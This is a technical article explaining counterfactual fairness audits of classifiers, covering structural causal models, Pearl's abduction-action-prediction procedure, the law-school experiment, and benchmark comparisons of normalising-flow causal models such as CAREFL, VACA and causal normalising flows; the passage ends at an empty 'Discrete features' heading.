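# Counterfactual fairness audits of deep classifiers with normalising-flow causal models

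## The fairness criterion and the causal models behind it

An automated decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person been of a different sex or race, for example, with their background factors unchanged. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced this criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness*, with fields such as insurance, lending, hiring and policing in mind. Models in those fields learn from past records, which can contain discrimination.

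The protected attribute, written A, is the characteristic on which a decision should not depend. Choosing which characteristics to protect is a value judgement that people make before any calculation. To audit a trained classifier, a program that sorts people into classes such as "accept" and "reject", an auditor works out what each person's features would have been with a different value of A. The auditor then runs the classifier on these altered features, called the person's counterpart, and checks whether the decision changes. Nobody can observe a counterpart, so the auditor has to compute it with a causal model. Normalising flows, a family of invertible neural networks, are one tool for fitting such a model to data.

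### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has one equation for each observed variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and a noise term. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, traces the idea to the econometricians of the 1940s and 1950s. Formally, the model consists of a set V of observed variables, a set U of unobserved variables, and a set F of functions. The variables in U, called exogenous noise or background factors, represent everything that affects the observed variables but that the model leaves unexplained.

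A small example will serve throughout. Applicants to a college belong to one of two groups, A = 0 or A = 1, and each has a test score X. The model has one interesting equation:

X = A + U

Here U is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of A. Scores in group A = 0 therefore have mean 0 and variance 1, and scores in group A = 1 have mean 1 and the same variance. The college's classifier accepts an applicant when X exceeds 1.

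A structural equation has a direction, unlike an equation in algebra. The right-hand side produces the left, so X = A + U means that group membership affects the score, and rearranging it to A = X − U would not make the score a cause of group membership. The causal graph records these directions as arrows, here A → X ← U. A descendant of A is any variable reachable from A by following the arrows forwards. Fairness researchers almost always assume that the arrows never form a loop, as Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) observe in their survey, *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*. Without loops, the values of the noise terms determine the value of every recorded variable, so a probability distribution over the noise gives a distribution over the data.

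Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving all the other equations unchanged. This differs from observing the variable. If a college learns that an applicant scored 2, the applicant becomes more likely to belong to group A = 1, because high scores are more common in that group. If a clerk enters a 2 regardless of the test result, the score gives no information about the group, because the constant has replaced the equation that linked them.

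### Abduction, action and prediction

An intervention describes what would happen to people in general, whereas a counterfactual concerns a particular person about whom we already know something. The calculation has to use that knowledge without contradicting the change. Pearl illustrates the difficulty with the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, but few accept that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have. In the first case, we treat Kennedy's death as a known fact and infer that there was another killer. In the second, we go back to before the shooting, change only what Oswald did, and work out what would have followed, without assuming that Kennedy died.

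Pearl's procedure for the second kind of sentence has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the exogenous noise from what is on record about the person.
2. Action: replace the equation for the variable in question by the hypothetical value.
3. Prediction: recompute everything else from the altered equations and the inferred noise.

For an applicant with A = 0 and a score of X = 0.5, abduction gives U = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Action sets A to 1, and prediction gives the applicant's counterfactual counterpart a score of X = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The classifier's threshold is 1, so it rejects the applicant and accepts the counterpart.

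The same calculation gives the flip rate, which is the share of people whose decision changes. An applicant with A = 0 gets in if U exceeds 1, while their counterpart gets in if U exceeds 0, so the decision flips if U lies between 0 and 1. For applicants with A = 1 the two thresholds are swapped, so the decision flips over the same range. U is a standard normal variable and falls in that range with probability 0.34, so the flip rate is 34% in both groups.

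Abduction was exact here because only one value of U is consistent with the applicant's score and group. Often, many values are consistent with the observed data. If the college had recorded only whether the applicant passed a threshold, a range of values would fit the record, and abduction would give a probability distribution over the noise U instead of a single number. The counterpart would then be a probability distribution over possible features.

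The applicant's 1.5 depends entirely on the equation X = A + U, which is easy to overlook when the arithmetic is this simple. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) does a similar calculation for a person's nationality and income, and adds that a different causal graph, or a different equation on the same graph, would have produced a different value.

### The definition of 2017

Let Ŷ be the predictor, the output of the algorithm, and let X now stand for all the recorded features other than A. Write E for one person's record, that is, for the facts X = x and A = a. Kusner and colleagues call Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every set of features x and every value a of the protected attribute,

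$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid E) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid E)$$

for every output y and every other value a′ that A can take. The subscript A ← a′ marks the action step: it denotes the output the algorithm would give in a world where someone had set A to a′. The record E, after the vertical bar, is the evidence for the abduction step. In words, take a person with features x who in fact belongs to group a, infer their background factors from that record, and compare the predictions they would get in group a and in group a′. The two predictions must have the same distribution.

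Both sides condition on the same evidence, X = x and A = a. The right-hand side sets the hypothetical group to a′ but still conditions on the person's actual group, because the background factors are inferred from the person's real record.

For a deterministic classifier, the left-hand side gives probability 1 to the decision the person actually got. The right-hand side can match it only if the counterpart gets the same decision for every noise value compatible with the record, except possibly on a set of probability zero. An algorithm that tosses a fresh coin in each world also satisfies the definition, because its outcomes have the same distribution in both worlds even though they often disagree. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version that would fail this algorithm, but preferred the one above, partly because they were unsure whether such independent randomness is unfair at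 all.

Fairness could instead be defined over the population rather than for each individual, by requiring that the average acceptance rate be the same if everyone had A = a as if everyone had A = a′. This criterion calls for interventions but no abduction. Kusner and colleagues object that equal averages could hide strong discrimination against half the population balanced by strong discrimination in favour of the other half. Anyone who replies that no such balancing takes place is making a counterfactual claim, because the reply compares the same individuals under A = a and A = a′.

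### A sufficient condition

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to make the predictor a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. Lemma 1 of the 2017 paper shows that any such predictor is counterfactually fair.

To prove this, let W be a variable that is not a descendant of A, and fix the noise at u. W's equation uses only W's direct causes and its noise. None of those causes can be A or a descendant of A, because W would then be a descendant of A too. The same holds for their causes, and so on back to the noise. So computing W never uses the value of A, and W is the same whether the action step sets A to a or a′. This is true for every u, and therefore for any distribution over u that abduction produces. It is also true of any function of non-descendants of A.

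Exogenous noise is never a descendant of A, because nothing in the model causes it. Any predictor of the form g(U) is therefore counterfactually fair. In the running example, the college could accept everyone for whom X − A exceeds some cut-off, since X − A equals U. This rule uses both A and its descendant X, but A's contributions cancel. The condition in the lemma is sufficient but not necessary.

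*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes two other ways to arrange the cancellation. A 2023 method by Zuo and colleagues computes an internal representation of the person and another of the counterpart, then feeds the predictor their mean, which is the same whichever of the two is real. A "plug-in" method averages the predictions, weighting each by the probability of the corresponding value of A. In the running example, the mean of a person's two scores is U + 0.5, which is another function of U. Both methods need correct counterparts.

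Ancestors of A also count as non-descendants, which can be awkward. If race is the protected attribute and the graph has an arrow from the mother's race to the person's race, the lemma allows a predictor to use the mother's race freely. Kusner and colleagues attribute this to the choice of protected attributes and would normally protect the mother's race too. Silva, one of the four authors, later regretted the wording of that passage because some readers had taken it to mean that every ancestor of a protected attribute must also be protected. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) leaves that decision to the modeller's judgement.

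### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

The oldest way to make an algorithm fair is to withhold A from it, an approach called fairness through unawareness. Kusner and colleagues argue against it with a small example. An insurer wants to predict accident rates, Y. Aggressive driving, U, which nobody records, causes accidents and makes people more likely to buy a red car, X. Members of one race, A, are more likely to drive red cars for unrelated reasons, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. The causal graph is A → X ← U → Y.

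Suppose the equations are linear, X = αA + βU and Y = γU, with A and U independent and none of the coefficients zero. If the insurer fits Y to X alone by least squares, the coefficient on X is

λ = βγ·Var(U) / (α²·Var(A) + β²·Var(U)),

which is not zero. Moving a person from a to a′ with U held constant changes X by α(a′ − a) and so changes the prediction by λα(a′ − a). The insurer never looked at race and charges by race all the same. If the insurer fits Y to X and A together, the coefficients come out as γ/β on X and −αγ/β on A. Substituting the equation for X gives

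(γ/β)(αA + βU) − (αγ/β)A = γU,

and A has dropped out.

With all three coefficients equal to 1, X follows the running example. If half the people have A = 1, Var(A) is 0.25 and the regression that omits A has a slope of 0.8, so each person's prediction differs from their counterpart's by 0.8. The regression that includes A predicts X − A, which is U, so the difference is zero. Buying a red car is evidence of aggression only after adjusting for A, the other reason people buy one, and a model cannot make that adjustment without A as an input.

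Adding A works here because race has no effect on accidents, but it does not work in general. The same paper gives two variants where it fails. In one, X is a neighbourhood that affects Y, an arrest record that partly reflects how heavily the police patrol there. In the other, A is gender, which directly affects Y, success after university, through discrimination. In both, an ordinary regression on X and A reproduces the effect of A, so the modeller has to recover U first and then fit Y to U alone.

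### Neighbouring criteria

Many testing tools change the protected attribute A in a person's record, leave the other columns alone and check whether the output changes. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) point out in *FlipTest* that this detects direct use of the attribute but misses the use of features correlated with it. For example, a hiring model whose only inputs are hair length and work experience has no gender column to flip. A counterfactual must also change the features that A affects. In the loan example of *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025), these include other entries in the applicant's record that gender influences directly or indirectly.

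Column-flipping can both miss unfairness and flag a fair rule, as the running example shows. The college's classifier ignores A, so flipping the column never changes a decision and the test detects nothing, although 34% of applicants would get a different decision from their counterpart. A rule that accepts when X − A exceeds 0 is a function of U and so counterfactually fair, but the test flags it as discriminatory. An applicant with A = 0 and X = 0.5 passes at 0.5, then fails at −0.5 when the column is flipped. The altered record, with A = 1 and X = 0.5, describes a different person, whose U is −0.5. Kusner and colleagues make the same distinction in their supplement, between comparing one person across two worlds and comparing two people who share a value of X.

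Individual fairness, a criterion of Cynthia Dwork and co-authors, requires that similar people get similar predictions. It needs a measure of distance between people, and the predictions for any two people may differ by no more than a constant times that distance. By raw score, the applicant at 0.5 and the counterpart at 1.5 are far apart, so individual fairness allows them to be treated differently. If the distance is instead the difference in U, it is zero for these two, and they must get the same prediction. A causal model can therefore supply the distance that individual fairness leaves unspecified. The two criteria still differ. A sharp cut-off at 1 separates applicants at 0.99 and 1.01 in the same group, which violates individual fairness but has no bearing on the counterfactual criterion.

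Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in each group, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), or more generally that Ŷ be statistically independent of A. The college's classifier fails this test because it accepts 16% of the group A = 0 and 50% of the group A = 1. We can check parity from a table of decisions, without a causal model. Whether parity would guarantee counterfactual fairness is a separate question, and the answer depends on how a person's noise in one world relates to their noise in the other.

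Two further group criteria use the true outcome Y. Equality of opportunity requires equal acceptance rates among the people who would succeed, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1). Predictive parity requires positive predictions to be right equally often in each group. Kusner and colleagues distrust both criteria where A affects Y, because the outcome then contains the unfairness the criteria are supposed to detect.

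Black and colleagues note that disparate impact in the United States and indirect discrimination in the United Kingdom do not require a causal link to the protected status. A classifier could therefore pass a counterfactual audit and still be open to challenge in court.

### The law-school experiment

The 2017 paper tried the idea on a survey by the Law School Admission Council covering 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade (FYA) from race, sex, grade-point average before law school (GPA) and score on the LSAT entrance exam. The researchers trained on 80% of the students and tested on the rest.

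They distinguish three levels of causal assumption. At the first, the predictor uses only recorded variables that are not descendants of A. That was no help here, because they believed that race and sex affect both GPA and LSAT, which left nothing to predict from. At the second level the modeller postulates an unrecorded cause. They chose a student's "knowledge", K, which is independent of race R and sex S and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each result j (GPA, LSAT or FYA) then has its own weighted sum,

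$$m_j = b_j + c_j K + d_j R + e_j S$$

where b, c, d and e are numbers to estimate. GPA varies normally around its sum, and so does FYA, with variance 1 and with b fixed at 0. LSAT follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts, whose mean is the exponential of its sum.

GPA and LSAT do not determine K exactly, so abduction gives a distribution over K for each student. The researchers computed this distribution by simulation and called the predictor built on K "Fair K".

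The third level is fully deterministic. GPA, LSAT and first-year grade (FYA) each equal a linear function of race and sex plus an error term. Abduction then consists of predicting a student's GPA and LSAT from race and sex and subtracting each prediction from the actual score. "Fair Add" predicts FYA from the two residuals. The running example X = A + U is a model of this kind.

| Predictor | What it uses | Prediction error (RMSE) |
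|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | GPA and LSAT with the effects of race and sex subtracted | 0.918 |

RMSE is the root-mean-square error, so lower is better. The two fair predictors have errors 5% and 6% above the full model's. That looks like a small loss of accuracy, though the dataset may be part of the reason. Silva describes it as having a relatively low signal-to-noise ratio, and where even the full model predicts poorly, there is little accuracy to lose.

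The researchers then audited the two conventional predictors. They assumed the model with K was true, generated students from it with their actual race and sex and again with altered values, and compared the distributions of predicted grades. Both predictors' results shifted for every change of race they tried, though the unaware model's shifted less than the full model's. Changing sex made almost no difference because sex had almost no effect on the inputs in the fitted model, where the weights on GPA were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and the weights on LSAT were 1.1 for both.

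This audit is a weaker check than the definition requires because it compares distributions across the whole population, which could coincide even if individual predictions moved in offsetting directions. It also assumes that the causal model used to build Fair K is correct. The paper acknowledges this and describes the experiment as a test of how the algorithm behaves when its assumptions hold. Finally, there is a gap between the lemma and Fair K, because the lemma covers functions of K, whereas the predictor uses an estimate of K that depends on the student's grades, race and sex.

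Black and colleagues repeated the audit with a classifier that predicts whether a student will land in the top or bottom half of the class. They built counterparts once from the K model and once without a causal model, using optimal transport, which pairs the members of two groups to minimise the total distance between partners. Changing race moved the prediction from the bottom half to the top for 811 students under the K model and 835 under optimal transport, and moved none the other way under either method. The students who flipped under optimal transport tended to be Black applicants with higher GPAs and LSAT scores than those who flipped under the K model, so the two methods disagreed somewhat about who was affected, despite the similar totals. Still, the finding of discrimination by race does not depend on the K model alone.

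Fair K remains a baseline for newer methods. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) reports an error of 1.086 for Fair K on Black and White students only, against 1.052 for a competitor that did little to reduce unfairness. These figures can't be compared with those from 2017 because they come from a different regression on a different subset. The newer method also depends on an inferred ability variable, and its guarantee fails if that variable is still entangled with race.

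### A criterion for predictors, not outcomes

Counterfactual fairness applies to the prediction or decision, Ŷ, and does not assess whether the outcome being predicted, Y, came about fairly. Suppose Y is whether a borrower defaults, and employers' prejudice makes members of one group more likely to lose their jobs and then default. A bank with perfect foresight could set Ŷ = Y, but this predictor would not be counterfactually fair, because group membership, A, is a cause of Y and hence of the prediction. A bank that decided by tossing a coin would satisfy the criterion. The criterion limits what information about a person may affect the prediction, and accuracy is a separate goal to pursue within that limit.

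An auditor must therefore keep the causal graph of the outcome separate from that of the predictor. In Tang and colleagues' basketball example, gender affects a player's height, height affects the position on court, and position affects the points scored over a season, so gender affects points only through height and position. A regression that takes gender, height and position as inputs has an arrow from each of them directly to its prediction, whatever the graph for real points looks like. The causal model for an audit must cover A and X, but the audit needs no data on Y. The trained classifier is then added to the model as a function of its actual inputs.

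Silva accuses a well-known survey by Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim of conflating the two. In one of their examples, A is gender, performance is X = −A + U₁ and salary is Y = A + X + U₂, so A cancels and salary is U₁ + U₂. Gender makes no difference to pay, although people with A = 0 perform better by one unit, and the survey counts this against counterfactual fairness. Silva replies that the example contains no predictor for the criterion to apply to. If someone wanted to predict salary, the fair prediction would be U₁. Anyone who thinks the difference in performance ought to count should declare the arrow from A to X acceptable, which path-specific versions of the criterion allow.

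Silva takes seriously a harder objection from borrowers themselves. If the world will go on treating a borrower badly, the risk of default is real, and a lender that ignores the part of it due to prejudice may leave the borrower with a debt they cannot pay. Silva answers that a lender can screen out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction and rank the rest by the fair one. Silva also argues that refusing the loan seems kind only while the borrower bears most of the loss from default, and that public funds or tax incentives for banks could change this.

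## How normalising flows recover background factors

In the running example, abduction took a single subtraction because we knew the equation X = A + U and could solve it for U. An auditor usually has only a table of records and a causal graph, so they must fit an equation for each variable and then solve the fitted equations for the background factors of every person in the audit. Normalising flows can be used for these equations because their structure guarantees that they can be inverted.

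### Abduction before flows

Linear equations are easy to invert, and a linear equation followed by one invertible curve is not much harder. An ordinary neural network can fit almost any relationship between causes and effect, but in general it has no inverse. Parafita and Vitrià (2020), in *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs*, call calculating the noise the main hindrance to more flexible causal models, and suggest that this is why few people had used neural networks for counterfactuals.

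When no formula gives the noise, we can look for it by sampling. The crudest method is rejection sampling, which draws values of U at random, computes the features they would produce, and keeps the draws that reproduce the person's record. In the running example, no draw will give a score of exactly 0.5, so we have to accept any score within, say, 0.01 of it, and about one draw in 140 qualifies. If one hidden factor affects two recorded features, a draw has to match both at once, and at similar odds only one in 20,000 does. For that case, Parafita and Vitrià use importance sampling, which keeps every draw but weights it by how probable it makes the record.

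Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is more efficient. It steps from one candidate value to another, favouring values that fit the record, and after many steps the visited values approximate the distribution of the noise given the record. However, the search must start again for each person, and its result is always approximate.

A variational autoencoder replaces the search with a second neural network, the encoder, which estimates the distribution of the noise in one step. A decoder then turns noise back into features. This is fast, but the encoder can only choose from a limited family of distributions, and the decoder may not return the original features. A simple check is to "change" a person's protected attribute to the value it already has. The counterpart should then be identical to the person. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*,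 attribute this requirement, called composition, to the axioms of David Galles and Judea Pearl. If an autoencoder rebuilds a score of 0.98 as 1.03, and the college's classifier rejects the applicant but accepts the copy, the audit counts a flip even though the applicant's group has not changed. *The Causal Round Trip* (2025) points out that flows have zero reconstruction error by construction, though the same construction can limit which distributions they can represent.

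Some researchers fitted a separate network to each variable given its direct causes. Parafita and Vitrià used a small flow for each variable, which already made abduction exact for continuous features. Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, object that such models need many parameters and accumulate errors. In the prediction step, one network's output is the next network's input, so mistakes can grow along a long causal path. They instead use a single network for the whole model. It still computes a counterpart one variable at a time, so some error can still accumulate.

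### What a flow computes

A normalising flow T takes a record x of d numbers and returns d noise values, u = T(x). The designer chooses a simple distribution for the noise, usually independent standard normals. Since T is invertible, each record corresponds to exactly one point in the noise space, and the change-of-variables formula gives the record's probability density:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_U(T(x)) + \log\left|\det J_T(x)\right|$$

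J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives ∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ. Its determinant measures how much T stretches or squeezes the space around x. In one dimension, an increasing T maps a short interval of width dx to an interval of width T′(x)dx. The two intervals have the same probability, so p(x) = p_U(u)·T′(x).

Computing the determinant of a general matrix takes a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of d. Autoregressive flows avoid this by putting the variables in a fixed order and letting each noise value depend only on its own variable and earlier ones:

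$$u_i = \tau(x_i;\, h_i), \qquad h_i = c_i(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The function τ, called the transformer (no relation to the language-model architecture), is strictly increasing in xᵢ. The conditioner cᵢ is a neural network of any complexity, whose output hᵢ sets the shape of τ. Because uᵢ does not depend on later variables, every entry of the Jacobian above the diagonal is zero. The Jacobian is therefore triangular, and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries.

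To run the layer backwards, we start with x₁, which depends on u₁ alone. Knowing x₁, we can compute h₂ and solve τ for x₂, and so on for the remaining variables. We never have to invert the conditioner, so it can be an ordinary neural network. Going from data to noise takes one pass, since all the x values are already known, but going from noise to data takes d steps because each x value depends on the earlier ones.

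Training adjusts the network's weights to maximise the average of log p(x) over the records, a procedure called maximum likelihood that does not require the true noise values. The first term of the formula increases as the flow sends records closer to the centre of the noise distribution, where the density is highest, but the second decreases as the flow squeezes them together.

### The applicant in a one-variable flow

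For the college's test scores, the simplest flow shifts and rescales the score by amounts that depend on the group:

$$u = T(x; a) = \frac{x - \mu_a}{\sigma_a}$$

This is an affine transformer, and here the conditioner is just a table with a μ and a σ for each group. With standard normal noise, the formula above becomes

$$\log p(x \mid a) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x - \mu_a}{\sigma_a}\right)^2 - \log \sigma_a$$

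The values that maximise its average are each group's mean and standard deviation. With many applicants, the mean approaches 0 for group A = 0 and 1 for group A = 1, and the standard deviation approaches 1 for both. Training on only scores and group labels then gives the flow T(x; a) = x − a, which is the equation X = A + U solved for U.

The applicant with A = 0 and X = 0.5 gets u = 0.5 and a density of 0.35. Running the flow backwards with a = 1 gives 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, the same counterpart as before.

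Although the inversion is exact, the function being inverted is estimated from a sample. Random error in the two means and standard deviations gives this applicant's counterpart a standard error of about 0.15 with 100 applicants per group, and about 0.015 with 10,000. If a person's counterpart lies close to the classifier's threshold, whether the decision flips can therefore depend on the sample.

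### Causal normalising flows

An autoregressive flow needs an order for its variables, and a causal model without loops supplies one, with causes before effects. Monti, Khemakhem and Hyvärinen (2020), in *Autoregressive flow-based causal discovery and inference*, treated the two orders as the same and used a flow to predict interventions and counterfactuals. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues developed the idea into CAREFL, a model with affine transformers, in *Causal Autoregressive Flows* (2020). An order carries less information than a graph because it lets every variable depend on all the earlier ones, including those that are not its direct causes.

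Javaloy and colleagues build the graph itself into the network, by deleting the conditioner's connections to everything except a variable's direct causes. They call the result a causal normalising flow and make three assumptions about the process that produced the data:

- The equations are invertible, so that the noise and the data determine each other, and they are differentiable in both directions.
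- The causal graph has no loops.
- The noise terms are independent of one another, so there are no hidden common causes.

The user must also supply at least a correct causal order.

Their Theorem 1 restates a result by Quanhan Xi and Benjamin Bloem-Reddy. It covers models with independent noise terms in which each variable depends only on its own noise term and earlier ones, and increases with its own. If two such models produce the same distribution of data, their noise terms differ only by a separate invertible transformation of each term. A flow that fits the data perfectly therefore returns h₁(u₁), h₂(u₂) and so on, where each hᵢ is an invertible function, without mixing one variable's noise with another's.

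The unknown hᵢ does not change the counterfactual. Suppose the designer of the college's flow had chosen noise spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The trained flow would return Φ(x − a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Our applicant's noise would be Φ(0.5) = 0.69 instead of 0.5. Running the flow backwards with a = 1 applies the inverse of Φ and adds 1, which again gives 1.5, because prediction undoes the rescaling applied during abduction. Javaloy and colleagues tested this by fitting flows with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, to data generated from normal noise. The fit got worse, but the counterfactual errors barely changed.

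In real data, the third assumption needs a separate check. As Javaloy and colleagues acknowledge, maximum likelihood does not test whether the recovered noise terms are independent, so a trained flow can still produce dependent noise terms, which violates the assumption.

### Why one layer is enough, and two can be too many

Flow designers normally stack many layers to fit complicated distributions. In a causal flow this causes trouble, which a three-variable chain from Javaloy and colleagues shows:

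$$x_1 = u_1, \qquad x_2 = 2x_1 + u_2, \qquad x_3 = 3x_2 + u_3$$

Solving for the noise gives u₃ = x₃ − 3x₂, which involves only x₃ and its direct cause. In any such model, each noise term depends only on its own variable and that variable's direct causes, because the variable's equation contains no other observed variables. A single layer from data to noise, with connections only from direct causes, has the same structure.

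Now use two layers, each with only the permitted connections. Let the first compute z₂ = x₂ − c·x₁ and z₃ = x₃ − d·x₂, and let the second compute u₃ = z₃ − e·z₂. Substituting gives

$$u_3 = x_3 - (d + e)\,x_2 + ec\,x_1$$

x₁ and the noise of x₃ are now directly linked, which the graph rules out. The model has to learn during training that the product ec should be zero, and with limited data it may not.

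Building the flow from noise to data instead does not help. Each variable in the chain depends on the noise of all its ancestors, as in x₃ = 6u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃. A network in this direction therefore needs at least as many layers as the longest causal path has arrows, and even then it may contain spurious links when run from data to noise. Javaloy and colleagues compared the designs on a four-variable chain, and the single layer from data to noise, with the full graph built in, gave the best results on every measure.

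When only part of the causal graph is known, the method groups the variables whose relations are unclear into a block and orders them arbitrarily within it. The flow then separates the noise terms of different blocks but may mix those within the same block. Counterfactuals that change a whole block remain valid, but changing a single variable inside a block would require knowing the causal arrows within it.

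### Intervening by changing the noise

Many flow designs have no separate equation to replace with a constant in the action step, because the whole model is one function from noise to data. Javaloy and colleagues leave the network unchanged and alter the noise:

1. Run the person's record through the flow to obtain all the noise values.
2. Overwrite the chosen variable in the record, run the flow again, and keep only that variable's new noise value.
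3. Put this value in place of the old one, leave the other noise values as they were, and run the flow backwards.

The record (1, 3, 10) from the chain has noise values (1, 1, 1). To set x₂ to 5, the second step computes a new noise value of 5 − 2 × 1 = 3. Running the flow backwards on (1, 3, 1) gives (1, 5, 16). Replacing the equation for x₂ with the constant 5 gives the same answer, since 3 × 5 + 1 = 16. The new value must be one that could have occurred in the original data, or no noise value will produce it.

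As a shortcut, CAREFL's original program set all the other variables to zero in the second step. This gives the right noise only for a variable without causes, which is often the case for sex or race in an auditor's graph.

VACA, an autoencoder that Sánchez-Martín, Rateike and Valera published in 2022, has a different problem. It uses a graph neural network to pass information along the arrows of the causal graph, and simulates an intervention by cutting the arrows that lead into the chosen variable. Javaloy and colleagues construct a three-variable model that VACA could fit perfectly and still get wrong after an intervention. With x₁ = 2, x₂ set to 4 and no noise in x₃, the true value of x₃ is 7, but the cut network returns 12 because its intermediate layers learned to work with the original x₂ and cutting the arrows does not recalibrate them.

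### Accuracy and speed on synthetic data

Researchers measure counterfactual error on synthetic data, where they know the equations and can compute the true counterfactuals. Javaloy and colleagues generated 20,000 training records from each of twelve synthetic models, plus 2,500 each for validation and testing. They gave the causal normalising flow, CAREFL and VACA similar tuning budgets, replaced CAREFL's faulty intervention method with their own, and repeated every experiment five times. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the counterfactuals and the time per evaluation in microseconds (µs) for three non-linear models.

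| Synthetic model | Causal normalising flow | CAREFL | VACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle (3 variables) | 0.13; 0.58 µs | 0.17; 0.83 µs | 4.19; 23 µs |
| Simpson (4 variables) | 0.12; 0.60 µs | 0.17; 0.81 µs | 1.50; 38 µs |
| Large backdoor (9 variables) | 0.01; 0.60 µs | 0.08; 1.18 µs | 0.82; 138 µs |

The two flows fitted the observed data equally well in all three cases, but CAREFL's counterfactuals were worse. On a linear chain of five variables the difference was larger, at 0.08 against 0.46, again with almost no difference in fit. An auditor who checks only how well a flow reproduces the data would miss these errors.

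These tests are easier for flows than they appear, because in all twelve models each variable either always rises or always falls with its own noise, whatever the values of its causes. In x₂ = 10x₁ − u₂, for example, x₂ always falls as u₂ rises, and the flow can absorb the minus sign into its rescaling of the noise. In real data, a variable might rise with its noise for some people and fall for others, and a flow could fit such data perfectly while giving the wrong counterparts. The experiments therefore measure how accurately a flow estimates counterfactuals when the same-rank assumption holds, but not how large the errors are when it fails. *Position* (2025), which calls for more rigorous synthetic experiments in causal machine learning, sketches a test of causal flows on randomly generated models that need not be invertible.

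In *CausalProfiler*, Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) built a generator for such random models. They compared its output with eleven of the flow benchmarks on a range of measurable properties and found that the benchmarks occupied a "very narrow region" of the space. They then tested the methods on the average effect of an intervention, which is easier to estimate than an individual counterfactual. On models with 15 to 20 variables, small neural networks for equations and 1,000 records, VACA had a mean squared error of 0.009 and the causal normalising flow 0.016. VACA took 5,760 seconds against the flow's 10,733, but it crashed on 5% of the tasks and the flow on none.

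With 50 records instead of 1,000, on slightly larger models, the flow's error rose from 0.016 to 0.036, while VACA's barely changed. Panayiotou and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from these settings, and average effects are a poor guide to any one person's counterpart. Even so, VACA's poor results in the original comparison did not carry over to a wider set of models. The flow's sensitivity to sample size also matters because many audits have far fewer than 20,000 records.

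### More layers without breaking the graph

Restricting the flow to one layer limits the distributions it can represent, to a degree that depends on the transformer. A single affine layer with normal noise can only shift and stretch a normal distribution, so it treats every variable as normally distributed once its causes are fixed, whereas incomes, for example, are usually skewed. Such a flow preserves a person's distance from the mean in standard deviations, which is not the same as preserving their rank if the groups' distributions have different shapes. Javaloy and colleagues got consistently better results when they replaced the affine transformer with splines, which are flexible increasing curves made of several pieces.

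Zhou, Lu and Xu (2024), in *Causally Consistent Normalizing Flow*, remove the restriction instead. Their example is a college where gender and age affect an applicant's score and the score alone determines admission. In an ordinary stack of layers, information about gender reaches the admission decision through the middle layers, bypassing the score. A generator with this fault would produce admissions that differ by gender among applicants with equal scores, which contradicts the causal graph.

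They solve this by sorting the variables into batches, so that every variable comes after all its causes. Gender and age form the first batch, score the second and admission the third. Each part of the network transforms one batch and leaves the other variables unchanged. When the flow generates data, the part that produces the score receives finished values for gender and age, and the part that produces admission receives a finished score. A part can have any number of layers, because all of them use the same finished causes. The network needs at least as many layers as there are variables on the longest causal path.

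Zhou and colleagues measured spurious dependence in a four-variable chain. It was zero for their model and for the single-layer causal normalising flow, 0.16 for a causal normalising flow with several layers, and 0.20 to 0.32 for CAREFL. They then compared the counterfactual errors of their model, the single-layer flow and VACA on six synthetic models (see table).

| Synthetic model | Zhou and colleagues | Single-layer causal flow | VACA |
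|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.14 | 0.79 | 34.62 |
| Simpson | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| M-graph | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.19 |
| Network | 0.25 | 0.41 | 13.20 |
| Backdoor | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.88 |
| Chain | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.26 |

The extra layers help on three models, make no difference on two and slightly worsen results on one. Evaluation took 1.6 to 3.9 times as long as with the single-layer flow. The Triangle and Simpson equations differ somewhat from those of the same name in the earlier comparison, so the two tables do not match. These benchmarks, too, are monotone in each variable's own noise. In the M-graph model the causes multiply the noise, but the multiplier never changes sign.

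Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, extend Theorem 1 by proving that recovering the noise up to a separate invertible rescaling for each variable is enough to answer every counterfactual question about a model. They also place causal flows in a larger family that includes a model based on flow matching, which learns a velocity field that moves points gradually between noise and data. If each variable's velocity depends only on that variable and earlier ones, the resulting map is triangular and increasing, like that of an autoregressive flow.

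Other work relaxes the assumptions. *Flow IV* (2025) lets noise terms depend on one another and models their joint distribution with a second flow, but it needs an instrumental variable, which is a variable that influences the outcome only through the cause under study. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) covers models in which a variable need not always rise or always fall as its noise increases, a case the flow benchmarks leave out.

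### Discrete features

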